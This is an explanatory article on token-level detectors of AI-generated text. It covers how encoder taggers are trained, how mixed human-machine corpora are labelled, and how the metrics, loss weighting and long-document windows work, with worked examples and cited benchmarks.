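# Token-level labelling for detecting AI-generated text: how encoder classifiers are trained and how well they transfer across generator models

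## What it means to label a text token by token

Detecting AI-generated text means working out, from the wording alone, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Most detectors are document-level, which means they return one label or score for a whole text. A token-level detector, or token tagger, labels each token as human or machine, so its output shows where in a document the machine-written passages are. A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, usually a word or part of a word.

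The generator is the language model that wrote the machine part of the text, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. It picks each token based on the ones before it. The tagger, which labels the text, is usually built on an encoder such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa. An encoder processes the whole text at once and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the words on both sides of it. A small classifier then uses each vector to label its token.

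When a text has a single author, document-level detection now works very well. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 benchmarks. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a plain prompt, each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written documents, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

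Mixed text is harder to classify, partly because the correct label is unclear. Some benchmarks count any text that has passed through a model as machine-written, even if a person wrote forty sentences and the model only polished six of them. In one of these benchmarks, the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing exceeds a threshold. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram's results on such texts because the two definitions give the same document different labels.

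Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark...*, put human documents through eight rounds of machine editing, from 15% of the sentences up to all of them. RADAR, a document-level detector from 2023, correctly classified 99.9% of the unedited government reports, but only 0.1% after a model had polished 15% of the sentences. Mixing human and AI text does not explain all of that drop, since RADAR labelled nearly every report human and detected only 0.4% even when the model had rewritten every sentence. But a document-level detector that recognised the AI editing would still have given all eight edited versions the same label, "AI-involved", without showing an editor which sentences to ask about.

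### The task in symbols

Write a text as a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Each token xₜ has a hidden label cₜ, which is 0 if a person wrote the token and 1 if a generator did. The task, as Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, set it out, is to recover the whole sequence c₁, …, cₙ from the passage alone. A token tagger estimates, for every position t,

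P(cₜ = 1 | x₁, …, xₙ)

and marks the token as machine-written when the estimate passes a threshold, often 0.5.

The estimate for position t depends on the whole text, including later tokens. Gritsai, Khabutdinov and Grabovoy (2024), in *Multi-head Span-based Detector for AI-generated Fragments in Scientific Papers*, worked with documents in which machine text could start in the middle of a sentence, where the surrounding words are much more informative than the word itself. Their competition also used four labels instead of two (human, ChatGPT, synonym replacement and machine summary), which barely changes the formal task.

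With an encoder, the last step from vector to probability is short. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, take the vector hₜ for a word, form a weighted sum of its numbers, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ:

pₜ = σ(a · hₜ + b)

The weights a and b are the same for every word. Whatever the tagger knows about context is therefore already in hₜ.

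*HACo-Det* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels words instead of tokens because different models split the same word into different tokens. It combines the predictions for a word's tokens into one prediction for the word. Lu and colleagues instead gave every token the label of its word. The two tasks are nearly the same, but a word that splits into four tokens counts four times in the second.

### What a label can mean

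At best, a token label records who produced a word, and even that requires a convention. Suppose a person writes "The results was surprising" and a model corrects "was" to "were". Su and colleagues attribute a word left unchanged by a rewrite to its original author, so one of the four words would be labelled machine-written. Bsharat and colleagues label every word of a rewritten sentence as machine-written, so all four would be. Su and colleagues describe their rule as one of many possible definitions. Comparing scores across two datasets without checking which rule each one used would be a mistake.

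A yes-or-no label also leaves out how heavy the edit was. Bao and colleagues therefore predict two numbers for each word: the probability that a model edited it, and the size of the edit if so. Replacing a word with a near-synonym counts as a small edit, and inserting a word counts as the largest possible edit. Neither number captures deletions, because deleted words are no longer in the text to be labelled.

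Token labels don't show who came up with the ideas in a text. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from August 2026, when Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's editorial pages, defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. The flag and the defence could both be correct, because a person can use AI to word an argument that is their own.

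To separate the source of the wording from the source of the ideas, Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer science students and faculty write 50 stories from outlines of machine-written stories. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of these stories, while IdeaLens, a document-level detector trained on outlines so that it has little wording to rely on, flagged 68%. When a model instead wrote documents from full outlines of human texts, Pangram 4 flagged 92.4% and IdeaLens 6.8%. A perfect token tagger would be closer to Pangram 4 in both tests, because it would mark no words in the 50 stories and every word in the model's documents. A school or journal whose rule is about ideas would therefore need a different tool.

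### Sentences, boundaries and probability scores

The term "fine-grained detection" also covers several related tasks. One is sentence labelling, which gives each sentence a single label. Su and colleagues derive sentence labels from word labels by majority vote. A detector that labels only whole sentences treats each one as having a single author, so it cannot locate a change of authorship within a sentence.

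Boundary detection means finding the single point where a human opening gives way to a machine continuation. SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, ran this task in 2024, and the overview paper, *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (2024), lists it as boundary identification. The organisers had a generator continue the start of a human text. *DeepPavlov at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (2024), from one of the competing teams, reports that entries were scored by the distance in words between the predicted switch and the true one. A tagger can also describe a document in which a machine paragraph sits between two human ones, which a single boundary cannot. Anyone who needs a boundary can still work it out from the tags.

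Probability scoring is the easiest to confuse with tagging, because it also computes a number for every token. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used detector of this type, takes the log-probability of each token under a language model, subtracts the value expected at that position, and adds up the differences to classify the whole document. Each difference alone is very weak evidence. Lu and colleagues tested raw token scores on mixed texts and found an AUC between 0.53 and 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In tests by Su and colleagues, the best probability-based method reached an AUC of 0.53 on single words.

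The weakness arises because a short stretch of text holds little evidence. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports average log-likelihood scores for human and machine passages of different lengths. At 200 tokens, the averages differ by 0.46 and the standard deviation within each group is about 0.4, so the groups overlap but are distinct. At 10 tokens, the averages differ by 0.13 and the standard deviation is above 1.1. The paper estimates that this kind of score needs about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine passages while wrongly flagging 5% of human ones.

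A tagger that labels single words must also use evidence from the neighbouring words. Lu and colleagues averaged each token's score with the scores around it, which raised the AUC on the same texts to between 0.68 and 0.95. An encoder already combines information from neighbouring tokens in the vector it computes for each token. Some taggers add a conditional random field, a layer that discourages isolated label changes.

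### The measures, on one sentence

Here is an invented sentence of 20 words, each treated as one token. A person wrote the first 12 and a generator wrote the 8 after the bar. The number after each word is a tagger's estimated probability that a machine wrote it.

> We (0.03) walked (0.04) to (0.05) the (0.06) lake (0.08) before (0.07) breakfast (0.10) and (0.12) nobody (0.15) spoke (0.20) until (0.55) the (0.62) | shimmering (0.90) water (0.70) offered (0.85) a (0.45) profound (0.95) sense (0.92) of (0.60) calm (0.88)

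With a threshold of 0.5, the tagger marks nine words as machine-written. Seven are machine words, and the other two, "until" and the second "the", are human. The tagger misses one machine word, "a".

| Measure | What it is | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all tokens with the right label | 17/20 = 85% |
| Precision | share of marked tokens that are machine-written | 7/9 = 78% |
| Recall | share of machine tokens that the tagger marks | 7/8 = 87.5% |
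| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 82% |
| False positive rate | share of human tokens that the tagger marks | 2/12 = 17% |
| AUC | chance that a random machine token scores above a random human one | 93/96 = 0.97 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | recall once the threshold is high enough to mark at most 1% of human tokens | 6/8 = 75% |
| Boundary error | distance in words between the predicted and the true switch | 2 words |

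The AUC comes from comparing every machine word with every human word, which makes 96 pairs. The machine word scores higher in 93. In the other three, "a" scores below "until" and the second "the", and "of" scores below that same "the".

Recall at a 1% false positive rate allows no false alarms here, because one among twelve human words is a rate of 8%. The threshold therefore has to rise above 0.62, and the tagger then misses "of" as well as "a".

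The first marked word, number 11, counts as the predicted switch. The true switch is at word 13, so the boundary error is two words. Mean absolute error is the average of these distances over many texts, regardless of whether the prediction was early or late. If the tagger placed the switch six words late in a second text, the mean would be four words.

Many papers report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for machine tokens and the F1 for human tokens. Here those scores are 82% and 87%, so the macro-F1 is 85%.

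By majority vote, the whole sentence counts as human, 12 words to 8. The tagger's marks lead to the same label, 11 to 9, so it would score full marks on the sentence-level task even though that label ignores the eight machine words. This is one reason sentence scores tend to be higher than word scores. In tests by Su and colleagues, the same DeBERTa tagger reached a macro-F1 of 0.966 on sentences and 0.831 on words.

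Accuracy is misleading when machine-written words are rare. A tagger that marks nothing is 60% accurate on the example. If the human part were lengthened to 152 words and the machine part kept at 8, the same tagger would be 95% accurate, with a recall and an F1 of zero. Bsharat and colleagues found a similar result with GigaCheck, a detector that locates machine-written spans. On news articles in which a model had edited 15% of the sentences, GigaCheck had an accuracy of 82.9% and an F1 of 1.5% for the machine class. When the model had edited every sentence, accuracy fell to 15.7% and F1 rose to 23.9%. F1 also depends on the mix of human and machine words, because a tagger with fixed error rates puts a smaller share of its marks on human words when the text contains fewer of them. Recall and the false positive rate are each computed within one class, so they don't inherently depend on the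 mix, and neither does AUC.

The false positive rate matters most to the people a detector judges. Desai and colleagues argue that falsely accusing a human writer is far worse than missing a machine text, and that a serious detector needs a rate near zero. Researchers therefore often fix the rate, commonly at 1%, and report recall at that rate. Some choose the threshold in advance. Rajendhran and colleagues set theirs on roughly 80,000 human documents, then measured an average false positive rate of 0.6% on other benchmarks. This is closer to real use, where nobody can adjust the threshold to texts whose authors are unknown.

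A 1% false positive rate means that a document-level detector wrongly flags one human writer in a hundred, while a token tagger marks about ten words in a thousand-word human essay. If the tagger's errors are scattered, nearly every writer has some words marked. Lu and colleagues give the example of a 216-token scientific abstract whose second part was written by GPT-5. Their method caught all 87 machine tokens but wrongly marked 12 of the 129 human ones, for an accuracy of 94% and a false positive rate of 9%. It marked nothing in the original abstract, which was entirely human-written.

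The term "token-level accuracy" can describe a detector that never labels individual tokens, so readers need to check how it was calculated. Suppose a document-level detector judges a 900-token text correctly and a 100-token text wrongly. If the evaluator gives every token its document's verdict, the detector scores 90% "token-level accuracy", although it judged only one of the two documents correctly and did not locate AI-generated text within either. The figure is document accuracy weighted by length. Similarly, to compare their method with sentence-level detectors, Lu and colleagues state that they copy each sentence's score to all its tokens and then compute a token AUC. This is a fair way to put different methods on one scale, but the sentence-level detectors still do not label individual tokens.

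## Where the human and machine labels come from

To train a token tagger, researchers need texts in which they already know who wrote each token. They build mixed texts themselves or record people writing with a model, because readers asked to mark the machine-written parts often do little better than chance. The method matters because a tagger learns whatever separates the two labels in its training texts, including accidental differences that come from how researchers made them. Such a difference is called a shortcut, and it raises the tagger's score on texts made the same way but doesn't help on others.

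### A human opening continued by a model

The simplest way to get labelled text is to keep the start of a human text and have a model write the rest. *M4GT-Bench* (2024), a detection benchmark, does this with peer reviews and student essays. The labels are exact because the first k words are known to be human and the rest machine-generated. *TM-TREK at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (2024), an entry in the boundary-detection competition, converts k into a label for every token so that an ordinary token tagger can learn the task.

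The human part always comes first and authorship changes only once, so a tagger can learn a shortcut from the order: late tokens are usually machine-written, and no human token ever follows a machine one. Neither rule holds for a document with a machine-written paragraph in the middle of human text. A fixed boundary makes position an even stronger cue. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, includes a set of texts that keep exactly the first 30 tokens of each human source. The benchmark uses this set to test document-level detectors, but a tagger trained on it could label the first 30 tokens human and the rest machine from position alone.

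Training data can also cover few genres and generators. In the boundary task of *SemEval-2024 Task 8*, all 5,349 training texts were peer reviews continued by ChatGPT. A tagger trained on them may learn how ChatGPT writes reviews but little about machine text in general.

Su and colleagues object that a single switch between human and machine text oversimplifies how people write with models. Lu and colleagues avoid this by switching repeatedly. They divide a human text into blocks of four sentences, keep a random number of sentences, from one to four, at the start of each block, and have a model write the rest. Authorship can then change many times, and the labels stay exact. However, every switch falls between sentences, and every block opens with a human sentence. If the model writes as many sentences as it replaces, sentences 1, 5, 9 and so on are always human. In a second version, Lu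 and colleagues choose the number and positions of the switches at random, which removes the regular spacing, but the switches still fall between sentences.

### Gaps filled in by a model

Another method masks passages in a human text and has a model fill the gaps. For *LLMTrace*, a corpus of English and Russian texts, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) mask randomly chosen sentences and have GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash replace them. The model has to fit its sentences to the human text on both sides of the gap, and machine passages can appear anywhere. The labels are again exact, and the corpus stores them as the positions of the first and last characters of each machine passage. Of the 79,342 texts labelled this way, about 27,700 contain both human and machine writing.

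The gaps are whole sentences, so a tagger trained only on them gets no examples of a switch between human and machine text within a sentence. The choice of generators also limits the data. Tolstykh and colleagues used only strong models because gap-filling is difficult, and OpenAI and Gemini models produced at least 90% of the mixed test texts.

Yang and colleagues have the model replace either 15–35% or 50–75% of a text's characters, in one passage at the end or in two to four separate passages. This lets researchers compare versions of the same source text. However, the single passage always comes last, so a classifier can use position as a shortcut for predicting the labels, as it can with continuations.

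LLMTrace also contains machine-written texts that people edited. The editors added phrases of at least five words inside machine-written paragraphs, and sometimes wrote every second sentence. A program then compared each edited text with the model's original, character by character. Unchanged characters outside the regions the editors marked count as machine-written. These texts do switch between human and machine writing in mid-sentence, but a tagger trained on them could learn to label misspelled words as human if the editors' typing errors are common. One published example has "out affroach" where the sense requires "our approach", presumably because an editor mistyped it.

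### Rewriting, and three ways to label one sentence

Continuation and gap-filling produce passages with one clear author. Rewriting does not, because the model receives a human sentence and returns one that shares many of its words. Here is an invented example:

> **Human:** We tested the drug on mice and the results were good.
>
> **Polished:** The results were promising when we tested the drug on mice.

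Two words in the polished version, "promising" and "when", are new. The other nine come from the human sentence, but the model has moved "the results were" to the front. There are at least three reasonable ways to label the result:

- **Whole sentence.** Every word is machine, as in the corpus of Bsharat and colleagues.
- **Same word.** A word stays human if it occurs anywhere in the original passage in the same tense. This is the rule of Su and colleagues.
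- **Same order.** A program finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both versions, and only those words stay human. Here the sequence is "we tested the drug on mice". Software that highlights changes between two drafts often works in a similar way.

With H for human and M for machine, the labels are:

| Rule | The | results | were | promising | when | we | tested | the | drug | on | mice |
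|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | M | M | M | M | M | M | M | M | M | M | M |
| Same word | H | H | H | M | M | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| Same order | M | M | M | M | M | H | H | H | H | H | H |

The share of the sentence labelled as machine-written is 100%, 18% or 45%, depending on the rule. A tagger that marks only the first five words as machine-written would be 45% accurate under the first rule, 73% under the second and 100% under the third. Some of a tagger's apparent mistakes on polished text are therefore due only to the choice of labelling rule.

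The whole-sentence rule gives labels that are literally true, since the model output every word, including the ones it copied. But if the model changes one word in thirty, the tagger has to recognise 29 human words as machine-written. The same-word rule avoids this, but it accepts matches from anywhere in a passage that may be several sentences long. Common words like "the" and "of" nearly always occur somewhere in the original, so they stay human even in a clause that the model invented. A tagger could therefore do fairly well by labelling common words human and rarer ones machine. The same-order rule takes account of words being moved, but small differences in length can change its labels. If the clause about the results had been longer than the clause about the mice, the human and machine labels would have been swapped.

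The two corpora also differ in how they choose what to rewrite. Su and colleagues' *HACo-Det* contains 11,200 texts averaging 3,934 words, and a model rewrote about four passages in each. GPT-4o changed the wording most and Llama-3 least, so under the same-word rule the number of machine labels depends partly on the generator. Bsharat and colleagues select sentences in a shuffled order, which prevents a tagger from relying on position. However, they tie each type of edit to a fixed amount of editing, so compression, for example, appears only at the stage where the model has edited half the sentences. Each stage also re-edits the sentences from earlier stages, so in the final version some sentences have been rewritten eight times and others only once, but they all get the same label.

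Pangram, the company behind the detector of the same name, labels each edited text with the amount of editing, so it doesn't have to decide who wrote each word. To build its training set of 60,000 texts, it gave human texts to three commercial models with 303 different editing prompts, such as "Make this more descriptive", and measured the editing by comparing the results with the originals. The labels don't show where the edits are.

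### Recorded writing sessions

Researchers can also record people writing mixed texts instead of constructing the texts themselves. CoAuthor, a dataset from Stanford University, contains 1,445 stories and argumentative essays that 63 writers wrote with help from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. According to Stanford's *What is CoAuthor?*, each session began with a prompt, which the writer continued freely. The writer could ask GPT-3 for suggestions at any point, then accept, dismiss or edit them. The system logged every insertion, cursor movement and suggestion with its time, so researchers can replay a session and see where each character came from.

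These labels record exactly who entered each character, but not always where the idea came from. If a writer dismisses a suggestion and then types the same text by hand, those characters are labelled human.

Tolstykh and colleagues criticise CoAuthor because its frequent small edits add noise and make systematic evaluation harder. But most constructed corpora lack small edits within sentences, and Lu and colleagues chose CoAuthor as their realistic test. A DeBERTa tagger trained on constructed texts did no better than guessing on it. A tagger trained on CoAuthor itself could learn shortcuts, because every document opens with a prompt that counts as human and all the machine text comes from GPT-3. With only 63 writers, it could also learn to recognise particular people's habits, unless the researchers keep all of each writer's sessions in either the training set or the test set.

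### From characters to words to tokens

CoAuthor records authorship by character, while a tagger needs one label per token. Lu and colleagues make the conversion in two steps. They first label words:

1. The initial prompt is human.
2. If a person typed the first character of a word, the whole word is human. This covers writers who begin a word and finish it with the model's help.
3. Otherwise, the word gets the label of the majority of its characters.

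They then give each token the label of its word. The table applies these rules to three invented cases. For comparison, it also shows the rule of Bsharat and colleagues, which labels a word as machine-written if any part of it overlaps a machine-written region.

| Word | GPT-3 entered | The writer entered | Lu and colleagues | Bsharat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unbelievable | believable | un | human | machine |
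| walking | walk | ing | machine (4 of 7 characters) | machine |
| running | run | ning | human (4 of 7 characters) | machine |

In Bsharat and colleagues' corpus, the machine regions are whole sentences, so a region should rarely end inside a word. In CoAuthor, the choice of labelling rule can change the labels.

A tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Under Lu and colleagues' rules, all three tokens are labelled human even if GPT-3 entered the last two. If a tagger marked those two as machine-written, the evaluation would count two false positives. Such cases are probably uncommon because GPT-3 suggested whole sentences, but in them a token label can be less precise than the log it comes from. LLMTrace stores its labels as character positions, so whoever trains the tagger decides how to label the tokens in such words.

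### Single-author documents with copied labels

The easiest way to label tokens is to use documents written entirely by a human or entirely by a model, and give every token the label of its document. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) did this in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*. They collected about 1 billion tokens of human text, then had 21 models rewrite these texts or write new ones from details such as a title or summary, which produced another 1.9 billion tokens. Their best classifier labelled 99.6% of tokens correctly on a test set of 100 million tokens. It was built on Phi-4, a Microsoft model that processes text from left to right and is therefore not an encoder.

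Gromadzki and colleagues chose token labels because they hoped the classifier would identify the machine parts of mixed documents. But no document in the training or test data has both labels, so the 99.6% score doesn't measure this. The classifier could score well by classifying each document as a whole and giving every token the same label. Their design makes this easy because it joins the last token's vector, which summarises the whole text, to every other token's vector before classifying that token.

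The copied labels are exact when the model wrote the document from scratch. When the model rewrote a human document, any words it kept from the original also count as machine, as they do under the whole-sentence rule, but across the whole document.

### Topic-matched pairs and what they leave behind

A tagger trained on single-author documents can also rely on subject matter. If the human texts are restaurant reviews and the machine texts are school essays, words like "waiter" are enough to separate them. The usual remedy is to pair every human text with a machine text on the same topic. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes machine texts that match the human originals in topic and length, which it calls "synthetic mirrors". Pangram uses human texts from 2021 or earlier because few of those are likely to be unlabelled machine text.

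*DAMAGE* (2025) gives two examples of how to make a mirror. For a review, the prompt contains the original's star rating, business name and length. For a student essay, the model first suggests a title for the human essay, then writes a new essay of about the same length under that title. Tolstykh and colleagues also pair their single-author texts by topic, and they keep both texts of a pair in the same data split so that a detector isn't tested on a text whose partner was in its training data.

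Continuation and gap-filling keep the human and machine text on the same topic without extra work, because the model writes from the surrounding human text. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this is effective. They tried TextTiling, a 1997 method that divides a text where its topic changes, on their four-sentence blocks. Even with a modern detector scoring each segment, the AUC was only 0.52 to 0.56, so changes of topic revealed little about changes of author. In a corpus that joined unrelated human and machine passages, changes of topic could reveal where the author changes.

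Matching topics does not remove differences in formatting. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of single-author scientific documents. In three of them, the human texts were arXiv abstracts. Human abstracts in the SemEval-2024 set kept the line breaks of their source files, and their lines were typically 76 characters long, compared with about 480 for machine abstracts. Every human abstract contained a double space, but only 2% of the machine abstracts did, so checking for a double space classified 99% of the abstracts correctly.

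This evidence is document-level, but in a mixed text the same difference would mark exactly where the human-written lines end. The problem was weaker in the SemEval-2024 peer reviews, the genre used to train systems for the boundary task. Four formatting features separated human from machine reviews with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.997 for the abstracts.

To test whether detectors use these cues, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the layout of human ones without changing a word. This changed 42–58% of a public RoBERTa detector's correct classifications to incorrect ones, after subtracting the changes caused by a similar edit that kept the machine layout. RADAR's scores barely changed. The effect also depends on the tokenizer, since some, including DeBERTa-v3's, discard the extra spaces and line breaks before the text reaches the model.

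The remedy is to give all texts the same formatting before training. This raised macro-F1 from 0.33 to 0.65 for detectors trained on the affected sets and tested on benchmarks without the formatting differences.

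## How an encoder is trained to tag tokens and how its tags become passages

A pretrained encoder represents words in context, but it hasn't been trained to distinguish human from machine writing. Researchers turn it into a token tagger by adding a small classifier on top and training both parts on labelled texts, a step called fine-tuning. The tagger gives each token a probability, and a further step uses these probabilities to group tokens into passages.

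### From words to probabilities

The tokenizer usually splits a rare word into several tokens. Most datasets label whole words, so researchers have to decide whether to label the extra tokens. Lu and colleagues copy the word's label to every token, which makes rare words count more than common ones in training. Software that finds names of people and places commonly labels only the first token and leaves the others out of training. Every word then counts equally, but the tagger's output for the later tokens is meaningless and has to be discarded.

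The encoder's vector for each token, hₜ, has 768 numbers in a typical base-sized model. A linear layer converts it into two scores, one for human and one for machine:

zₜ = W hₜ + b

The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₜ(machine) = exp(zₜ,machine) / [exp(zₜ,human) + exp(zₜ,machine)]

With only two labels, this is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, so it is the same calculation Bao and colleagues use. The steps also work with a decoder (a model that processes text from left to right), as in Pangram 4.

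The linear layer has only 1,538 trainable parameters, while the encoder has over 100 million, so fine-tuning has to change the encoder itself. When Su and colleagues trained only the classifier on top of DeBERTa and left the encoder unchanged, macro-F1 on words fell from 0.831 to 0.571. Random labels score 0.433.

If the tagger gives different labels to the pieces of one word, another rule has to decide the word's label. Ram Mohan Rao Kadiyala's entry in the SemEval-2024 boundary task, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Inside the Dataset Powering the Next Generation of AI Text Detection* (2026), counts a word as machine-written if any piece of it has a machine tag. This catches more machine words but mislabels more human ones. If each piece of a three-piece human word had an independent 2% chance of a wrong tag, the word would have about a 6% chance of being labelled machine-written.

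### The training objective

Training adjusts the encoder to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the encoder gives the correct labels a low probability. In this invented example, a person wrote "The lake" and a generator inserted "shimmering", which the tokenizer splits in two. The last column is padding, a filler token that makes short texts as long as the others the encoder processes at the same time.

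| | The | shimmer | ing | lake | padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label copied to every piece | human | machine | machine | human | skip |
| Label on first piece only | human | machine | skip | human | skip |
| Predicted probability of machine | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | – |
| Loss for this token | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.36 | – |

The loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the tagger gave to the correct label. For "lake", that probability is 0.70 and the loss is 0.36. The loss for the whole text is a weighted average, called the cross-entropy:

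L = Σₜ mₜ w(cₜ) × [−log pₜ(cₜ)] / Σₜ mₜ w(cₜ)

Here cₜ is the correct label. The mask mₜ is 0 for padding and any other token to skip, and 1 for the rest. Without the mask, the tagger would also learn to label filler, which is easy and useless. The class weight w(cₜ) sets how much a token with that label counts. With equal weights, the loss in the example is 0.30 if every piece has a label and 0.23 if only first pieces do. If machine tokens count three times as much as human ones, the 0.30 loss rises to 0.33.

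Class weights are useful when one label is rare. In Su and colleagues' corpus, only about 12% of words have the machine label, so a tagger can keep its loss fairly low by favouring the human label. Their DeBERTa tagger labelled 96% of human words correctly but only 69% of machine words. The usual class weights would make each machine word count about seven times as much as a human one in the loss.

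The correction also distorts the probabilities. Suppose a token has a 20% chance of being machine-written, given the evidence. With a weight of 7, the loss is lowest when the tagger outputs 7 × 0.2 / (7 × 0.2 + 0.8), or 64%. At a threshold of 0.5, the tagger would then mark every token whose real chance is above 12.5%. Lowering the threshold of an unweighted tagger would have a similar effect without distorting its probabilities. Gritsai and colleagues did not use class weights in their competition entry but named them as a next step.

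Their entry changes the objective in another way. It has two linear layers on the same encoder, SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers. One layer separates human from machine tokens, and the other assigns one of the competition's four labels. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. To label a new stretch of text, the system first finds the highest machine probability among its tokens. If this is below 0.55, every token gets the human label, which removes weak false alarms from human text. Otherwise the four-label layer assigns the labels.

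In *DAMASHA*, Sai Teja, Siva Gopala Krishna and colleagues (2025) give unusually full training settings for a tagger built from two encoders, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. They trained it for up to five epochs, or passes through the training data, on batches of 64 texts of at most 512 tokens. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, increased through the layers, from 0.000001 in the lowest to 0.0001 at the top. They used smaller updates in the lower layers because those layers hold general information about language that large updates could destroy.

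Other teams use similar learning rates, but their other training settings differ. Su and colleagues trained DeBERTa with a learning rate of 0.00005 on two texts at a time, each up to 2,048 tokens long. Kadiyala trained DeBERTa-v3-base at 0.00002 for 30 epochs and found that the larger versions of the encoders did worse. Thirty passes over the training texts give a model many chances to memorise them, which is the problem that cross-fold labelling addresses.

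Some taggers produce unreliable probabilities after training. Sai Teja and colleagues corrected theirs with temperature scaling, which divides every score by one constant fitted on separate data. The constant was 0.17, which means the original probabilities were too close to 50%. Scaling moved a token at 62% to about 95%, for example. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 13 percentage points to 0.4. Scaling does not change which label is more likely, so it does not affect the tags at a threshold of 0.5. It matters when someone sets another threshold or shows the probabilities to a reader.

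### Replaced-token detection

Some encoders learn a similar task during pretraining. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced replaced-token detection, in which an encoder learns to find the tokens that another model has substituted. DeBERTa-v3 later adopted this method.

The procedure hides about 15% of the tokens in a text, and a small language model fills the gaps. If "nurse" and "pulse" are hidden in the invented sentence "The nurse checked the patient's pulse", the model might restore "nurse" but write "chart" in place of "pulse". The encoder receives the completed sentence and has to label every token as original or replaced. "Nurse" counts as original because it matches the hidden word. For each token, the encoder outputs σ(w · hₜ), which has the same form as a token tagger's probability, and the loss is again a cross-entropy over all tokens.

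BERT's pretraining, by contrast, hides about 15% of the tokens and trains the encoder to predict them, so the encoder learns from only those positions. With the same computing budget, Clark and colleagues' base-sized model scored 85.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 82.2 for BERT. The small model that supplies the replacements worked best at a quarter to half the encoder's size. Clark and colleagues suggest that a stronger one makes the task too hard for the encoder to learn from.

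This seems likely to help with finding machine text. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) argue in *ModernELECTRA* that the replacements are often near-synonyms, so the encoder has to learn fine distinctions between words in context. A tagger needs to make similar distinctions when a model has polished a human sentence.

But a replaced token usually stands alone among original ones, so the encoder can detect it as a word that doesn't quite fit its surroundings. In a passage written by GPT or Claude, the surrounding words come from the same model, and each word tends to fit very well. Fine-tuning would then have to train the encoder to detect something different, perhaps even the opposite.

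No published experiment isolates the effect on this task. The closest evidence is Su and colleagues' comparison of four encoders on the same corpus:

| Encoder | Pretraining includes replaced-token detection | Macro-F1 on words | Macro-F1 on sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | yes | 0.831 | 0.966 |
| XLNet | no | 0.823 | 0.952 |
| ELECTRA | yes | 0.750 | 0.874 |
| RoBERTa | no | 0.412 | 0.942 |

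DeBERTa-v3 scored highest, but XLNet scored almost as high and well above ELECTRA. RoBERTa's word score is suspicious because it is worse than random labelling, while its sentence score is higher than a majority vote over random word labels could produce. An error in matching RoBERTa's tokens to words might explain the mismatch. In DAMASHA's tests of single encoders with a CRF, ModernBERT, which was trained to predict hidden words, labelled 92% of tokens correctly and DeBERTa-v3 90%.

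A comparison of French encoders trained on the same texts, cited by Shtopko and colleagues, offers indirect evidence. The encoder trained with replaced-token detection was best at finding names, which is also a token-labelling task. It scored only 31.2 on tests that compare the meanings of whole texts, against 51.7 for an encoder trained to predict hidden words. The two also differed in architecture, so a clean test would train one architecture on the same data in both ways and then fine-tune both versions as taggers. Until someone does this, DeBERTa-v3's good results are no evidence that replaced-token detection caused them.

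### Documents longer than the encoder's limit

Many encoders accept at most 512 tokens, which is less than a page of dense text. It is easy to exceed this limit by accident when measuring text in words. Gritsai and colleagues split scientific papers into chunks of different lengths. Chunks of 512 words gave an F1 of 0.90 because they contained more than 512 tokens, so the encoder did not receive the end of each chunk. Chunks of 350 words fit within the limit and gave 0.96. Chunks of 185 words gave 0.91, presumably because the encoder had less context.

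Su and colleagues also found that longer chunks gave better results for both words and sentences. Splitting a document into separate chunks is especially harmful for tokens at the edges, which have context on only one side. Overlapping windows reduce this problem. Lu and colleagues ran DeBERTa on 512-token windows, each sharing 128 tokens with the next. In a document of 1,200 tokens, the windows would cover tokens 1–512, 385–896 and 769–1,200, so tokens 385–512 and 769–896 would each receive two probabilities.

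The simplest way to combine the estimates from overlapping windows is to average them. If token 390 gets 0.30 in the first window and 0.70 in the second, the average is 0.50. But token 390 is only five places from the start of the second window, so the second estimate uses almost no earlier text. In the first window, it is 122 places from the nearest edge. Weighting each estimate by its distance from the edge gives (122 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.70) / 127, or 0.32, so the token is still labelled human. Both methods only improve estimates near the edges of windows, and the tagger still can't compare a sentence with the author's style ten pages earlier.

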